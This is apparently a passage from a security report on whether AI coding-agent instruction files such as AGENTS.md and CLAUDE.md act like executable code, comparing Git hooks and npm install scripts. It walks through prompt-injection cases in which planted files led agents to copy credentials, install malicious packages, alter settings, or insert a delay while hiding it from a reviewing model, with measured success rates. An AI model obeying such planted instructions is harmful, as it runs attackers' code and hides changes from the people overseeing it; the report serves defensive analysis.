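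The 2024 flaw affected file systems that ignore capitalisation, as CVE-2014-9390 had ten years earlier. The hook ran during the clone, before the user could inspect the code. Git's *submodules* commit made the repair in the table, and the developers also tried a more general fix. Git's *clone* change stopped hooks from running during a clone because, according to its commit message, automatic hooks had "haunted the Git project in many a submodule-related CVE". The next maintenance release reverted the change because it had broken legitimate tools, among them Git LFS, which many projects use for large files. Even within Git, then, a general ban on automatic commands disrupted legitimate use more than the developers would accept.

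CVE-2025-48384 came from how Git handled the carriage return, an invisible character that some systems put at the end of a line. OSV's *CVE-2025-48384* (2025) explains that Git drops a trailing carriage return when it reads a configuration value, but didn't put quotation marks around a value ending in one when writing it. A submodule's path could therefore change between being written and being read. According to the discoverer's account, dgl.cx's *CVE-2025-48384* (2025), the flaw affected Unix-like systems. Hamano (2025), in *Git v2.50.1 and friends*, announced fixed versions on 8 July 2025, going back to the 2.43 series.

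Attackers have exploited this flaw outside the laboratory. GCVE's *CVE-2025-48384* reproduces its entry in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which adds a flaw only on evidence of exploitation. The entry sets 15 September 2025 as the deadline for applying the fix. It doesn't name victims and lists use in ransomware campaigns as unknown, so the scale of the attacks is unclear.

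The latest flaw that let cloning run code dates from 10 November 2026. The Hacker News' *Git Patches Flaw That Lets Malicious Repositories Execute Code During Recursive Clones* (2026) explains that Git won't let a symbolic link replace a .git folder, but this check didn't cover newly cloned submodules, which have a .git file instead. The project released the fix in version 2.56.1 and in six older series. CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans Git* (2026), a French government notice, lists all versions of Git as affected but adds that the developers believe only recursive clones are exploitable. Antipov (2026), in *Клонируете проект вместе с подмодулями?*, noted that Git's developers had patched a similar error two years earlier. GitHub advised users who couldn't yet install the fix not to clone untrusted repositories recursively, so in effect they couldn't rely on the rule for recursive clones.

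*Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes five other flaws repaired in the same release. One of them, CVE-2026-105437, involves configuration that does get copied in a clone. A project can include a .gitattributes file that tells Git how to treat particular files, and one of its attributes controls the size of the markers Git prints around conflicting changes. In a merge with many conflicts, a very large value could make Git corrupt its own memory. GitLab considered code-hosting servers the most likely targets. Marker size is not an obvious entry for a list of dangerous settings, and the flaw comes close to what King had worried about in 2017.

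Copying a repository can also do harm without running a command. *Git for Windows 2.53.0(3)* (Schindelin, April 2026) describes a fix for a flaw that could disclose a form of the user's Windows password to an attacker's server during a clone. Programs that reimplement Git also have to repeat its checks. OSV's *CVE-2026-52726* (2026) records a submodule flaw in Dulwich, a Python implementation of Git, that let an attacker plant hooks. Corgea's *go-git* reproduces an advisory for a Go implementation whose path checks had drifted from those Git added years ago. Instruction files have the same problem on a larger scale, since every coding agent has its own code for loading them and a safeguard in one doesn't protect users of another.

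### What carries over to instruction files

Git's record partly supports the premise that a repository file that can cause commands to run should stay inert until the user approves it. When a clone runs a stranger's code, Git's developers treat it as a flaw to fix, even when the path that triggers it is odd, and nobody in these discussions argued that a user who clones a repository has agreed to run its hooks. For a .git folder that arrives in an archive, however, Git has for most of its history told users to be careful. In an exchange that Hamano (2020) quotes, King recommended unpacking such a repository, cloning it locally and working in the clone, which leaves the configuration behind. This is good advice, but in the 2017 thread he had admitted that "nobody _actually_ does that". Git leaves it largely to other programs to make sure that viewing a repository isn't treated as consent to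 run its code.

The clone rule works because Git never sends the dangerous files. AGENTS.md can't be withheld in the same way because it exists to be shared. A closer model is .gitattributes, which lets a project assign a named filter to certain files but requires the command behind that name to come from the user's own configuration. Nieder wanted hooks to work in much the same way, with repositories choosing among hooks that the user keeps in a personal folder. An agent could follow this pattern if the instruction file asked for "the tests" and the user's settings specified which command to run. The gain would be smaller than in Git, because the user would usually choose a command like `npm test`, and the repository defines what that command runs.

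An ownership check would achieve nothing here. After a clone, the user's account owns every working file, including an AGENTS.md that a stranger wrote.

Bjarmason's narrower check looks more promising because it would interrupt only the users who have something to worry about. It requires a list of dangerous settings, which Git's developers could in principle compile, since the configuration consists of named keys and they can search the source code for every place where a value becomes a command. King was probably right that such a list would have gaps, but each gap would be an ordinary bug that somebody could find, report and fix for everyone.

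Instruction files are written in English, which has no such keys, so nobody can draw up the same list for them. A scanner could look for suspicious wording and might catch careless attackers, but it could not reliably predict how a model will respond, and the next version may respond differently to the same sentence. Instruction files also have no equivalent of the fish shell's fix, which switched off one setting and kept the rest.

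The remaining protections apply to the file as a whole, and they share the faults that Bjarmason found in safe.directory. Users would be asked to approve every harmless instruction file, and each approval would also cover later edits. Many of the files that dos Santos and colleagues studied changed repeatedly, so a permanent approval could soon apply to text the user has never seen. Making approval lapse when the file changes would solve that, but it would mean asking users more often.

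The harness can still use a list later, when it checks permissions before running a command. King's warning applies there too, because a shell gives the agent many ways to do the same thing, and a command may do more than its name suggests.

Git's history is also a reason to decide on defaults early. Its developers have had a defence against embedded bare repositories since 2022, but have not turned it on by default because some people's work depends on the old behaviour. AGENTS.md is less than two years old, so if agents began withholding unapproved instruction files now, some projects would have to change how they work, but far fewer than if toolmakers waited as long as Git has.

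## Install scripts and the move from automatic running to allowlists

Git's developers treat it as a flaw when copying a stranger's project runs the stranger's code. For sixteen years, npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, did much the same thing by design, running packages' install scripts automatically. It stopped in July 2026, after a run of large attacks, and developers now have to approve those scripts before they run. The change is a useful comparison for instruction files because npm had to remove a feature that people already relied on.

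### How an install script runs

A package is a bundle of reusable code, and the packages a project needs are its dependencies. Every npm package contains a file called package.json, which lists the package's dependencies and can also name commands, called install scripts, for npm to run before, during or after installation. The file is therefore data that can name commands to run, like a Git configuration that names a helper.

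Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as setting file permissions and compiling native modules (Rojas, 2026, *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*). Native modules are parts of a package written in a language such as C++ that need a separate build for each kind of machine. But npm's documentation advised that package authors "should almost never have to explicitly set" an install script, as quoted in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021).

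Installing a package also installs its dependencies, their dependencies and so on. The security company Aikido explains that under npm's old default, any package in that tree could define a script, and npm ran it before the developer had used any of the code. In *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, Marinho (2026) follows one path from ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript, through two other packages to keyv, a small storage library. A developer who installs ESLint has chosen only ESLint and has probably never heard of keyv. If keyv had an install script, though, npm would run it under that developer's account.

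### From hijacked accounts to worms

In November 2021, attackers used a maintainer's hijacked account to add malicious code to two inactive packages, rc and coa. Zahan and colleagues list both among the attacks that exploited install scripts, and note that each package had fewer maintainers afterwards.

In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool, with an install script that stole credentials. The script also instructed any AI command-line tools it found on the victim's machine to help search for valuable files. This reverses the order of an attack through a hostile instruction file, in which the attacker's instructions are meant to make an agent run commands.

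Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared the following month. When it found a maintainer's npm credentials, it used them to publish infected versions of that person's other packages. The first wave stole hundreds of secrets, and a new version followed in November. JFrog's *npm v12’s Biggest Security Change* concludes that the recent npm campaigns had different targets and payloads but all depended on npm running install scripts automatically.

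In March 2026, attackers compromised axios, a library with more than 100 million downloads a week. According to Rojas, they hijacked a maintainer's account and published versions that pulled in a malicious dependency, so the hostile code was in that dependency rather than in axios itself.

The ChainDrop worm, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, struck on 4 August. *Крупнейшая хакерская атака 2026 года* (Antipov, 2026) called it the largest hacking attack of the year. An attacker took over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer and published the first infected versions through the project's own release process, so they carried valid proof of origin. An install script then stole credentials for npm, GitHub and cloud services, which the worm used to republish itself. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) counted 444 packages and 2,212 infected versions across more than a dozen organisations in under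 four hours.

NopalCyber's *Shai-Hulud Resurgence* compares Likhith's figures with Aikido's, which include more packages (868) but fewer versions (1,381). Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, names Deliveroo, Picsart and Qlik among the organisations affected. The two billion installs in his title are the packages' normal monthly traffic, not a count of victims. By Likhith's timeline, the infected keyv release was the current version for less than two hours, so probably far fewer machines were infected.

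ChainDrop could also run without an installation. Microsoft found that the worm could use stolen GitHub credentials to add settings for Claude Code and VS Code to a repository, after which ordinary use of either program could restart the worm. Marinho points out that a security engineer who cloned the repository only to investigate the attack was therefore at risk. A count of the people who had run an install would not include that engineer.

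A smaller attack in May had already paired an install script with an agent hook. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026) records three npm packages from one account, each containing a credential stealer. The install script ran the stealer once, and a settings file registered it as a Claude Code hook that would run whenever a session started. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* reports five packages from two accounts, all published within an hour and imitating well-known libraries. OSV later linked the packages to a wider campaign called IronWorm.

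SafeDep explains that an attacker would want the hook as well because an install script runs once, whereas a hook can keep running for days or weeks and can outlast the package that brought it. But SafeDep's claim that the hook ran at every session in the affected project may be too strong. The settings file arrived in the package's own folder, while Claude Code reads the settings of the project the user has opened. SafeDep says somebody may have copied the file across, but doesn't show that this happened. Either way, the attackers had begun to treat an agent's settings as another place to start a program from. Install scripts can also plant instruction files, and Vulners' *MAL-2026-5597 Malicious code in 0x2ai-demo9 (npm)* lists a package that wrote a CLAUDE.md.

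### From an opt-out to an allowlist

For most of npm's history, users could turn install scripts off with the ignore-scripts flag. But few people use a protection they have to know about first, and the flag also skipped scripts that packages needed. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that a dependency fetched straight from a Git repository could bring its own npm settings, which could replace the Git program that npm called. Code could then run during installation even with the flag on because, as with Git's fsmonitor, a setting could name the program to run.

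Other package managers changed their defaults first. Bun, an alternative to Node.js (the program that runs most JavaScript outside browsers), already blocked dependencies' scripts unless the package was on a trusted list. pnpm, an alternative to npm, followed in January 2025, after a compromised release of the build tool Rspack carried malware in its install script. Gooding (2025) reports in *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default* that the change started a debate about compatibility.

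pnpm's first version of the block had a gap of its own, again involving dependencies hosted in Git repositories, which could still run some of their scripts during installation. Kochan, in *pnpm 10.26*, announced the repair. Its first allowlist also had a limit that Bjarmason would have recognised from safe.directory. In the example in the release notes, *npm pnpm 10.0.0*, an entry consists of a package's name and nothing else. Such an entry covers whatever that package publishes next, including a release from a hijacked account.

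npm made the change in version 12, on 8 July 2026, eighteen months after pnpm by Robert's reckoning. GitHub, which maintains npm, had announced it a month earlier and put warnings in the previous version so that developers could prepare. As GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) sets out, npm now runs a dependency's install script only if the project explicitly allows it. The block includes native modules that npm used to build automatically, even if their authors had written no script. One command lists the scripts that are waiting, and others approve or deny them. npm records the answers in the project's package.json, which GitHub tells developers to commit, so one person's approval serves the whole team. npm 12 also refuses dependencies from Git repositories and from remote web addresses unless the user allows them.

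If a script has no approval, npm skips it, prints a warning and continues the installation. Rojas presents this as a way to give developers time to migrate, and it avoids breaking every build on the first day. But an installation can then appear to succeed even though a package lacks a part it needs, and the developer may find out only when the program fails. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, notes that npm has an optional strict mode.

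Rojas also reports that coding agents now install dependencies on their own at a meaningful scale. An agent with a shell might respond to the warning by running the approval command just to get a build working, and package.json would then record an approval that no person had given. A harness can prevent this by always asking the user before it runs that command.

Some package managers now delay the installation of new releases in addition to using an allowlist. According to Robert, pnpm has made users wait 24 hours for a new release by default since April 2026, while npm has offered a similar delay since February but leaves it off by default. A one-day wait would have protected users from the infected version of keyv, because the registry's maintainers replaced it the same morning.

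### What broke, and what attackers did next

The evidence of breakage is mostly anecdotal. The developer coderbyheart had to move packages off JSR, another JavaScript registry, because npm 12 treats JSR's packages as remote downloads and the alternative was to allow all such downloads. That problem came from the rule on web addresses, not the one on scripts. A forum post for Node-RED, a tool for connecting devices and services, told package authors to look for alternatives to install scripts (*A reminder about the turning off of npm install scripts*). Robert expects projects with native modules to fail on build servers. These problems are a nuisance, but they affect a minority of packages, and an author can often avoid the script by publishing precompiled code.

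The benefit is harder to measure. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* argues that there would probably have been fewer worms in 2026 if npm had acted after the first Shai-Hulud attacks. This is plausible, since each new infection in those attacks depended on a script running. ChainDrop's use of install scripts four weeks after npm 12 came out doesn't refute this, because a new default protects only people who have the new version. npm normally comes with Node.js, and coderbyheart was installing npm 12 as a separate step. After the attack, Microsoft advised moving to npm 12.

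By September some attackers had stopped relying on code that runs at installation. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of recorded downloads whose malicious code ran only when a program used it. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, reports a worm that hit npm and PyPI, the main Python registry, and also activated only when somebody ran the code. OpenSourceMalware had predicted this shift, noting that a compromised library runs inside the application that uses it and so needs no install script. It also warns that a safer default can protect fewer people over time, since many developers have turned VS Code's automatic tasks back on and attackers still use them.

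These two cases suggest that the new default delays some attacks until the package's code runs, and prevents others on machines that install the package but never use it. Somebody may notice the malware during the delay. Two cases are too few to show how many attacks the default prevented. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, recommends it on roughly these terms, as a control that reduces the opportunity for attack without eliminating it.

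### How rare install scripts are

npm could afford to block install scripts because very few packages have them. Zahan and colleagues took a snapshot of the registry in June 2021, removed packages such as those that npm had already replaced for security reasons, and counted install scripts in the latest version of each of the rest. They also collected the package.json files of known malicious packages.

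| Group | Packages | With an install script | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packages kept in the study | 1,494,105 | 33,249 | 2.2% |
| Popular packages | 14,892 | 362 | 2.4% |
| Known malicious packages | 3,635 | 3,412 | 93.9% |

An install script was thus about 42 times as common among the malicious packages as among packages in general, but it is still weak evidence against any particular package. If one package in 10,000 were malicious, about one in 240 packages with install scripts would be, so an alarm for every script would nearly always be false. Zahan and colleagues searched the scripts for suspicious terms and found 74 packages, of which only 11 were malicious.

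A default block, however, only has to leave most harmless packages alone, not identify the malicious ones. About 98 in 100 harmless packages have no install script for npm to skip. At the same rate, a project with 80 dependencies would contain about two packages whose scripts someone has to decide whether to allow. Developers seem willing to accept that. More than half of the 470 package developers surveyed in the study agreed that install scripts were a sign of weakness in a package, and a larger share wanted to be told about them.

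The 93.9% figure is probably too high for all malware, because a hostile install script is easier to find than hostile code buried in a library. It also reflects what attackers did while npm ran the scripts automatically, and the attacks of September 2026 suggest that it will fall. The 2.2% figure is more than five years old, but the new default gives package authors even less reason to add install scripts, so blocking them is probably no more disruptive now than it was then.

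### The same calculation for instruction files

Nearly everyone who adds an AGENTS.md to a project wants agents to read it, since the file has little other purpose. Comparing that with npm's 2.2% is slightly unfair, because people who write install scripts presumably want those to run too. A fairer comparison would be the share of projects using coding agents that contain an instruction file. That share is likely to be far above 2.2% and will rise as the format spreads, so a block would probably affect a large part of the projects it covered.

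A small repository with one AGENTS.md would require only one approval decision, fewer than many npm projects require. But leaving that decision unanswered would be more disruptive than it is in npm, where most packages in a project still work if a script is skipped, and the author of an affected package can publish compiled code instead. If an agent skips AGENTS.md, the project loses all the benefit of the file. Its maintainers could move the guidance to the README, but it would pose the same risk there.

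A request to approve an instruction file is also less informative than a request to approve an install script. Install scripts are much more common in malicious packages than in honest ones, so a developer who sees one in a simple text-formatting library has some reason to be suspicious. If honest projects routinely carry an AGENTS.md, its presence in a hostile project is no warning, and the user has to judge the text. A waiting period wouldn't help much either. It works for popular packages because thousands of people and several security companies look at a new release on its first day, but an obscure repository may have no other readers.

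npm's rule also covers less than the phrase "off by default" suggests. It protects a project from its dependencies. As Robert notes, the project's own scripts still run. The list of approvals is in package.json, too, so someone who clones a stranger's repository and installs its dependencies gets the stranger's approvals along with the code. An AGENTS.md at the top of that repository corresponds to the project's own scripts, which npm 12 leaves alone.

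The closest equivalent of npm's rule would be for agents to ignore instruction files inside dependencies unless the user allowed them. Toolmakers could adopt this rule without inconveniencing many developers, because instructions for building and testing a library are meant for people who work on it, and most projects only use the library. The rule would not protect a user who clones a hostile project and starts an agent in it.

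## What instruction files have made agents do

The danger to that user depends on how often agents obey a hostile instruction file. Mindgard's test of Kilo is enough to establish the second premise, that such a file can cause a command to run without a separate decision by the user. But a weakness in one agent is a poor reason to interrupt everyone who clones a project, so it also matters how often these attacks work. Researchers have published demonstrations since March 2025, and a few attackers have tried the method on real targets. Many of the reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and so gain more when an agent obeys than when it refuses.

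### Instructions that reviewers cannot see

In March 2025 Pillar Security, which offers a scanner for instruction files, showed that an agent could follow text that a human reading the file wouldn't notice. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a test on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent whose rules files do the same job as AGENTS.md. Pillar's researchers wrote a rules file that looked like ordinary advice about web pages but also contained instructions in invisible characters. When they asked the agent for a simple web page, it included a script loaded from an outside site and didn't mention the script in its reply. A video shows the same attack on GitHub Copilot.

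Unicode includes some invisible characters. They have legitimate uses, such as joining several emoji into one or setting the direction of Arabic and Hebrew text. A person can't see them, but the model receives them with the rest of the file and can read a message encoded in them. Karliner found that they were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve a pull request, so even a careful reviewer would have missed them.

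Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept that position after Pillar sent more evidence. GitHub at first answered that users are responsible for reviewing what Copilot suggests, but on 1 May 2025 it began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning doesn't help people who clone the project and open it in a terminal.

No command ran in Pillar's test, and the user could have found the script by reading the page's code. Hidden characters are also the easiest part of the problem to fix, because a program can find them all without understanding the text. A harness could remove or display them before loading the file, though this would cause some false alarms over emoji and Arabic. It would not stop hostile instructions in plain words, which the later demonstrations used.

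### Demonstrations in which a command ran

Later in 2025, academic researchers Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested rules files on a larger scale in *"Your AI, My Shell"*. They used their testing tool, AIShellJack, to try 314 hostile payloads on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Reported success rates ranged from 41% to 84%, depending on the set-up. These rates are for the editors and models of 2025, so they are stronger evidence that agents often obeyed hostile instructions then than that they do now.

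Mindgard's attack on Kilo ran a harmless command that only wrote a word to a file, and Mindgard gives no success rate for it. Kilo's makers asked Mindgard to post its report in a public discussion, and by May 2026 the weakness still had no CVE number.

*OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) reports a similar result from Backslash, a company that sells security for coding agents. Backslash ran Codex in its non-interactive mode, which is meant for automated jobs and runs commands without prompting the user first. The user asked only for a greeting. Codex said the project required a preparatory step, copied a file of cloud credentials to another folder, and then said hello. The sandbox in this mode limits where the agent can write but not what it can read, and it blocks network access by default. Codex had therefore not sent the credentials to anyone, and an attacker would still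 have needed a way to collect them.

Current versions of Codex refuse that request. Waizman regards this as a fix for only one payload, because non-interactive mode still has no approval step and protection depends on the model detecting that a command touches a known credentials file. He recommends treating an AGENTS.md like a Makefile and reading it before starting the agent, which is sensible for a short file. He also advises against using non-interactive mode at all on repositories that the user didn't write.

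An instruction file can also appear after the user has inspected the repository. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test on Codex in an isolated environment without internet access. NVIDIA's red team gave a small program a malicious dependency. During the build, the dependency detected Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md into the project. The user had asked for a new greeting. Codex instead added a five-minute delay to the program and a comment that led the model summarising the pull request not to mention the delay.

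OpenAI received the report in July 2025. In August it concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA, which recommends its own scanning and filtering tools in the same post, calls this a fair assessment. The attacker's code was already running, so the attacker didn't need an instruction file to run a command. With the file, though, the delay went into the project's own code, where it would stay after the developers removed the dependency.

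Git's developers treat comparable cases as vulnerabilities, but coding agent vendors have mostly treated an agent following an instruction file as intended behavior. When these vendors have acted, they have blocked one payload or warned about one kind of character.

### Attacks on real targets

The best-documented attack on a real project failed. In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent, attacked six open-source projects within 37 hours. Cohen (2026), writing for Pillar in *Hackerbot-Claw*, thinks a person chose the targets and used a language model to do most of the work. One of the projects, ambient-code/platform, used Claude Code to review pull requests automatically. The attacker opened a pull request that replaced the project's entire CLAUDE.md with instructions to deface the README, commit unauthorised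 changes and post a false approval.

Claude Code identified the attempt within 82 seconds, refused, and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again, this time presenting the orders as a consistency policy, and Claude Code refused again.

The same attacker had more success with ordinary code. At akri, another of the six projects, adding one line to a shell script was enough, because the build server ran the script and a shell cannot detect suspicious commands. According to Cohen, Claude Code's refusal was the only defence in the campaign that stopped an attack at the point of execution. The other attacks either succeeded or ended when a person closed the pull request. Two refusals are a small sample, but they are good evidence that attackers can depend less on steering text than on a program.

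Other planted files have been found without evidence that any agent obeyed them. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra reported that VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, had received a growing number of skill files with risky or malicious instructions since the start of 2026. One contained instructions to steal access keys, presented as maintenance, and not to tell the user. No security engine detected it for nearly two months. They acknowledge that not every sample was harmful, and they name no victims.

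SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a branch of the Miasma worm that, in June 2026, pushed its files directly to GitHub repositories instead of going through the npm registry. Falcon Internet puts the number of affected Microsoft repositories at 73. The attackers planted a Cursor rules file there, along with hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which run whether or not a model follows instructions. If a developer's machine became infected, it would therefore be hard to attribute the infection to the rules file.

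According to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026), the security company JFrog reported a more recent campaign in the last week of October, in which attackers had seeded 42 repositories with hostile AGENTS.md files. The number of agents that followed those files may be far smaller, or zero. Workloft, which runs an unattended agent with real credentials, responded by building a scanner. It caught all ten hostile files that Workloft had written to test it and flagged 3 of 116 genuine files, but Workloft concedes that an attack written purely in natural language could get past it.

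### A file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described a case outside the laboratory in *Markdown Is the New Executable*. A coding agent on a customer's machine followed an instruction to install function-color, an npm package that researchers had already identified as malicious. The instruction was in an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, written to look like engineering notes. Forever's software, which the company sells to stop such installations, blocked this one before any code ran.

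Nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever points out that a web page can save a file to Downloads without the user's approval. This used to be fairly harmless, since operating systems require confirmation before running a downloaded program, but they don't require it before an agent reads a text file.

Forever then tested how reliably the attack worked. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex loads an AGENTS.md only from a trusted folder, but that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. When the researchers gave Codex any task in that folder, it changed its own settings and ran the attacker's package in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the package that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in a virtual machine.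 The new settings applied to the whole computer, so one successful attack would have affected every later session in any project.

The researchers reported that Claude Code was much harder to fool, and they wrote a separate CLAUDE.md for it. The file presented a settings change as a way to route traffic through a company's internal gateway, but the change sent the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, to an outside server. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses ones that look wrong, but it went through with this one about half the time.

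The two rates don't compare the agents fairly, because the files asked for different things. The 50% is the rate for an attack that the researchers had found to work on Claude Code, so Claude Code probably resists hostile files better than that on average. Wording also affected Codex, which refused a short request to install a package but accepted one buried in a long, dull document.

Forever's estimates of how many people are exposed are less clear than its test results. According to its executive summary, half of the companies it measured had employees who used coding agents. Later, it reports that about half of its customers ran an agent inside the Downloads folder. If both figures describe the same companies, nearly every company that used agents had someone running one in Downloads, which is hard to believe.

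The post also concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. But a toolmaker could change the design, for instance by not loading instruction files from a folder that websites can write to.

### How the user's request changes the result

A harmless instruction file can also lead an agent to run malicious code if it names a test command and somebody has tampered with the tests. In *Beyond the Payload*, academic researchers Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents run such code. They put malicious code in build and test files, not instruction files, in copies of 20 real repositories. They then ran Codex 1,920 times with GPT-5.4 and unrestricted permissions, varying what the user asked for and how. They counted an attack as successful if a planted secret reached a dummy server inside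 the test environment.

| What the user asked Codex to do | Runs in which the secret leaked |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

Running the tests was thus about five times as dangerous as fixing a bug, even though the attack was the same. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap between installation and testing to how the agent treated the files. During installation, it tended to check the build file for problems, but when asked to run the tests, it treated the test files as tools to use. Among runs in which it read the poisoned file, it raised an alarm in 36% of those involving installation and 11% of those involving tests.

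In some runs, the secret leaked even though the agent never opened the poisoned file. The rates Zhu and colleagues report imply that these runs account for roughly 8 of the 45 percentage points for running the tests. The model could not have refused because of the file's contents, since it knew only the name of the command.

The phrasing of the request had a smaller effect. Very terse requests lowered the success rate by about five points, and the paper gives two conflicting explanations. In one place it suggests that the agent explored the project more thoroughly and so discovered the poison, and in another that the agent did less. The paper's worked example supports the second explanation, since the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the poisoned tests.

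Adding security rules to the agent's guidance made it warn of attacks more often but didn't clearly reduce the leaks, often because the warning came after the code had run. A maintainer who writes "never run unverified code" in an AGENTS.md may therefore get better reports of attacks without preventing many of them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted attacks best in the study, but it too was most vulnerable when the user asked it to run the tests.

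### If the model can refuse, is the file still code?

Someone could accept this evidence and still argue that an instruction file isn't executable because it looks more like a request than a program. A shell runs any line it can parse, but a model can decline to follow an instruction, as Claude Code did twice in February.

The model's ability to refuse is a real difference, but the premise is about whether the user decides before a command runs, and a refusal is the model's decision. Antivirus software also stops many malicious programs, but those programs are still executable. The possibility of refusal does affect how much protection the file needs, which depends on what models refuse and how consistently.

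*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what models refuse. In role spoofing, text from another source imitates a message from the user. Workloft says a paper on role spoofing is about CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, but Edelman and colleagues put their forged messages in tool outputs, such as a fetched web page or an email, so their results bear on instruction files only indirectly.

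The main test used tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection tests. Edelman and colleagues compared how often each model carried out malicious requests from the real user with how often it carried out the same kind of request in a forged message. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the genuine requests and 29.7% of the forged ones. Across six models, the rate for forged requests was between 63% and 104% of the rate for genuine ones. Most refusals therefore depended on what was requested rather than on where the message had really come from.

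In a second test, the forged messages asked for ordinary office tasks, such as forwarding an email, drawn from the same pool as the user's own requests. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The researchers let the attacker insert any text without filtering, which a well-built tool might prevent.

Someone who writes an instruction file doesn't have to forge anything, because the harness delivers the file through the same channel as the user's requests. If a model's response to an order depends mainly on the order's content, the model will often refuse to copy credentials, as Codex now does. It is less likely to refuse to install a package or change a setting, because users ask for those things every day. Both of Forever's successful files contained an order of this more routine kind.

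The defence that Edelman and colleagues propose is also poorly suited to instruction files. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to detect when the model treats a tool's output as the user's words. The probes separated clean conversations from forged ones almost perfectly. But a CLAUDE.md arrives in a user message, so when the model treats it as one, there is no error for the probe to detect.

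### The arithmetic of repeated sessions

A model that usually refuses may still not protect a user for long, because the file stays in the repository and the agent loads it again in every session. Let p be the chance that the file succeeds in one session. If sessions are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A thief needs to steal an access key only once, so the risk grows with the number of sessions. If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each session, which is Forever's figure for Claude Code, the chance of at least one success in four sessions is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. At 5%, an assumed figure for a much more resistant agent, the chance over twenty sessions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Somebody who starts the agent once each workday might reach twenty sessions in a month.

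Real sessions on one machine are not independent, however, because they usually involve the same model, settings and file. An agent that refused yesterday will probably refuse today. Suppose the file works half the time for a tenth of users and never works for the rest. The average is still 5% per session, but after twenty sessions the attack has worked on only about 10% of users, not 64%. If every user's agent either always obeys or always refuses, the figure stays at 5% however many sessions they run. For an average rate of 5% per session, this kind of correlation therefore puts the true figure between 5% and 64%.

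That is reassuring for an individual user but less so for users as a group, because correlation doesn't change the expected number of victims when many people each start one session with the file. Correlation also makes a file easier for attackers to test in advance, because one that works on their own copy of an agent will probably work on other people's.

Models also change, and a new version may refuse what an older one obeyed, as happened with Backslash's payload. But even in autumn 2026, published measurements showed that resistance was far from perfect. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a set of tests from October, includes 30 cases in which the hostile instructions sat in emails, files or web pages and had to work within a single session. They succeeded in seven cases (23.3%) on Codex and five (16.7%) on Claude Code. Claude Code ran with an older model, Sonnet 4.5, and scored only 36.7% for useful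 work in the same tests, so some attacks may have failed because the agent couldn't carry them out rather than because it resisted them.

| Test | Location of the hostile text | Agent | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Rules files | Cursor and Copilot | 41% to 84% |
| Zhu and colleagues, August 2026 | Build and test files | Codex | 8.6% to 45.5% |
| *AutoRedClaw*, October 2026 | Emails, files and web pages | Codex | 23.3% |
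| *AutoRedClaw*, October 2026 | Emails, files and web pages | Claude Code | 16.7% |
| Forever Security, October 2026 | AGENTS.md | Codex | Over 90% |
| Forever Security, October 2026 | CLAUDE.md | Claude Code | About 50% |

These rates can't show whether resistance is improving, because the tests differ in almost everything and several of the models already have successors. The highest rates come from instruction files, as one would expect if agents trust those files more than other text. But Forever started from a file that a real attacker had prepared and then looked for one that would work on Claude Code, whereas the academic tests used fixed sets of attacks. A real attacker would also keep trying new versions, and the one who wrote the hostile CLAUDE.md in February produced a second version in only twelve minutes. A refusal rate measured against a fixed set is therefore likely to be higher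 than the rate against a real attacker.

Toolmakers who want to rely only on agents refusing hostile instructions would need an attack success rate far below any in the table. At one success in a thousand sessions, the formula gives at most a 10% chance of a successful attack over a hundred sessions with a hostile file, and most users will rarely or never encounter such files. Nobody has yet published a rate that low for hostile instruction files written by an attacker who keeps trying.

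## What a folder trust prompt authorises

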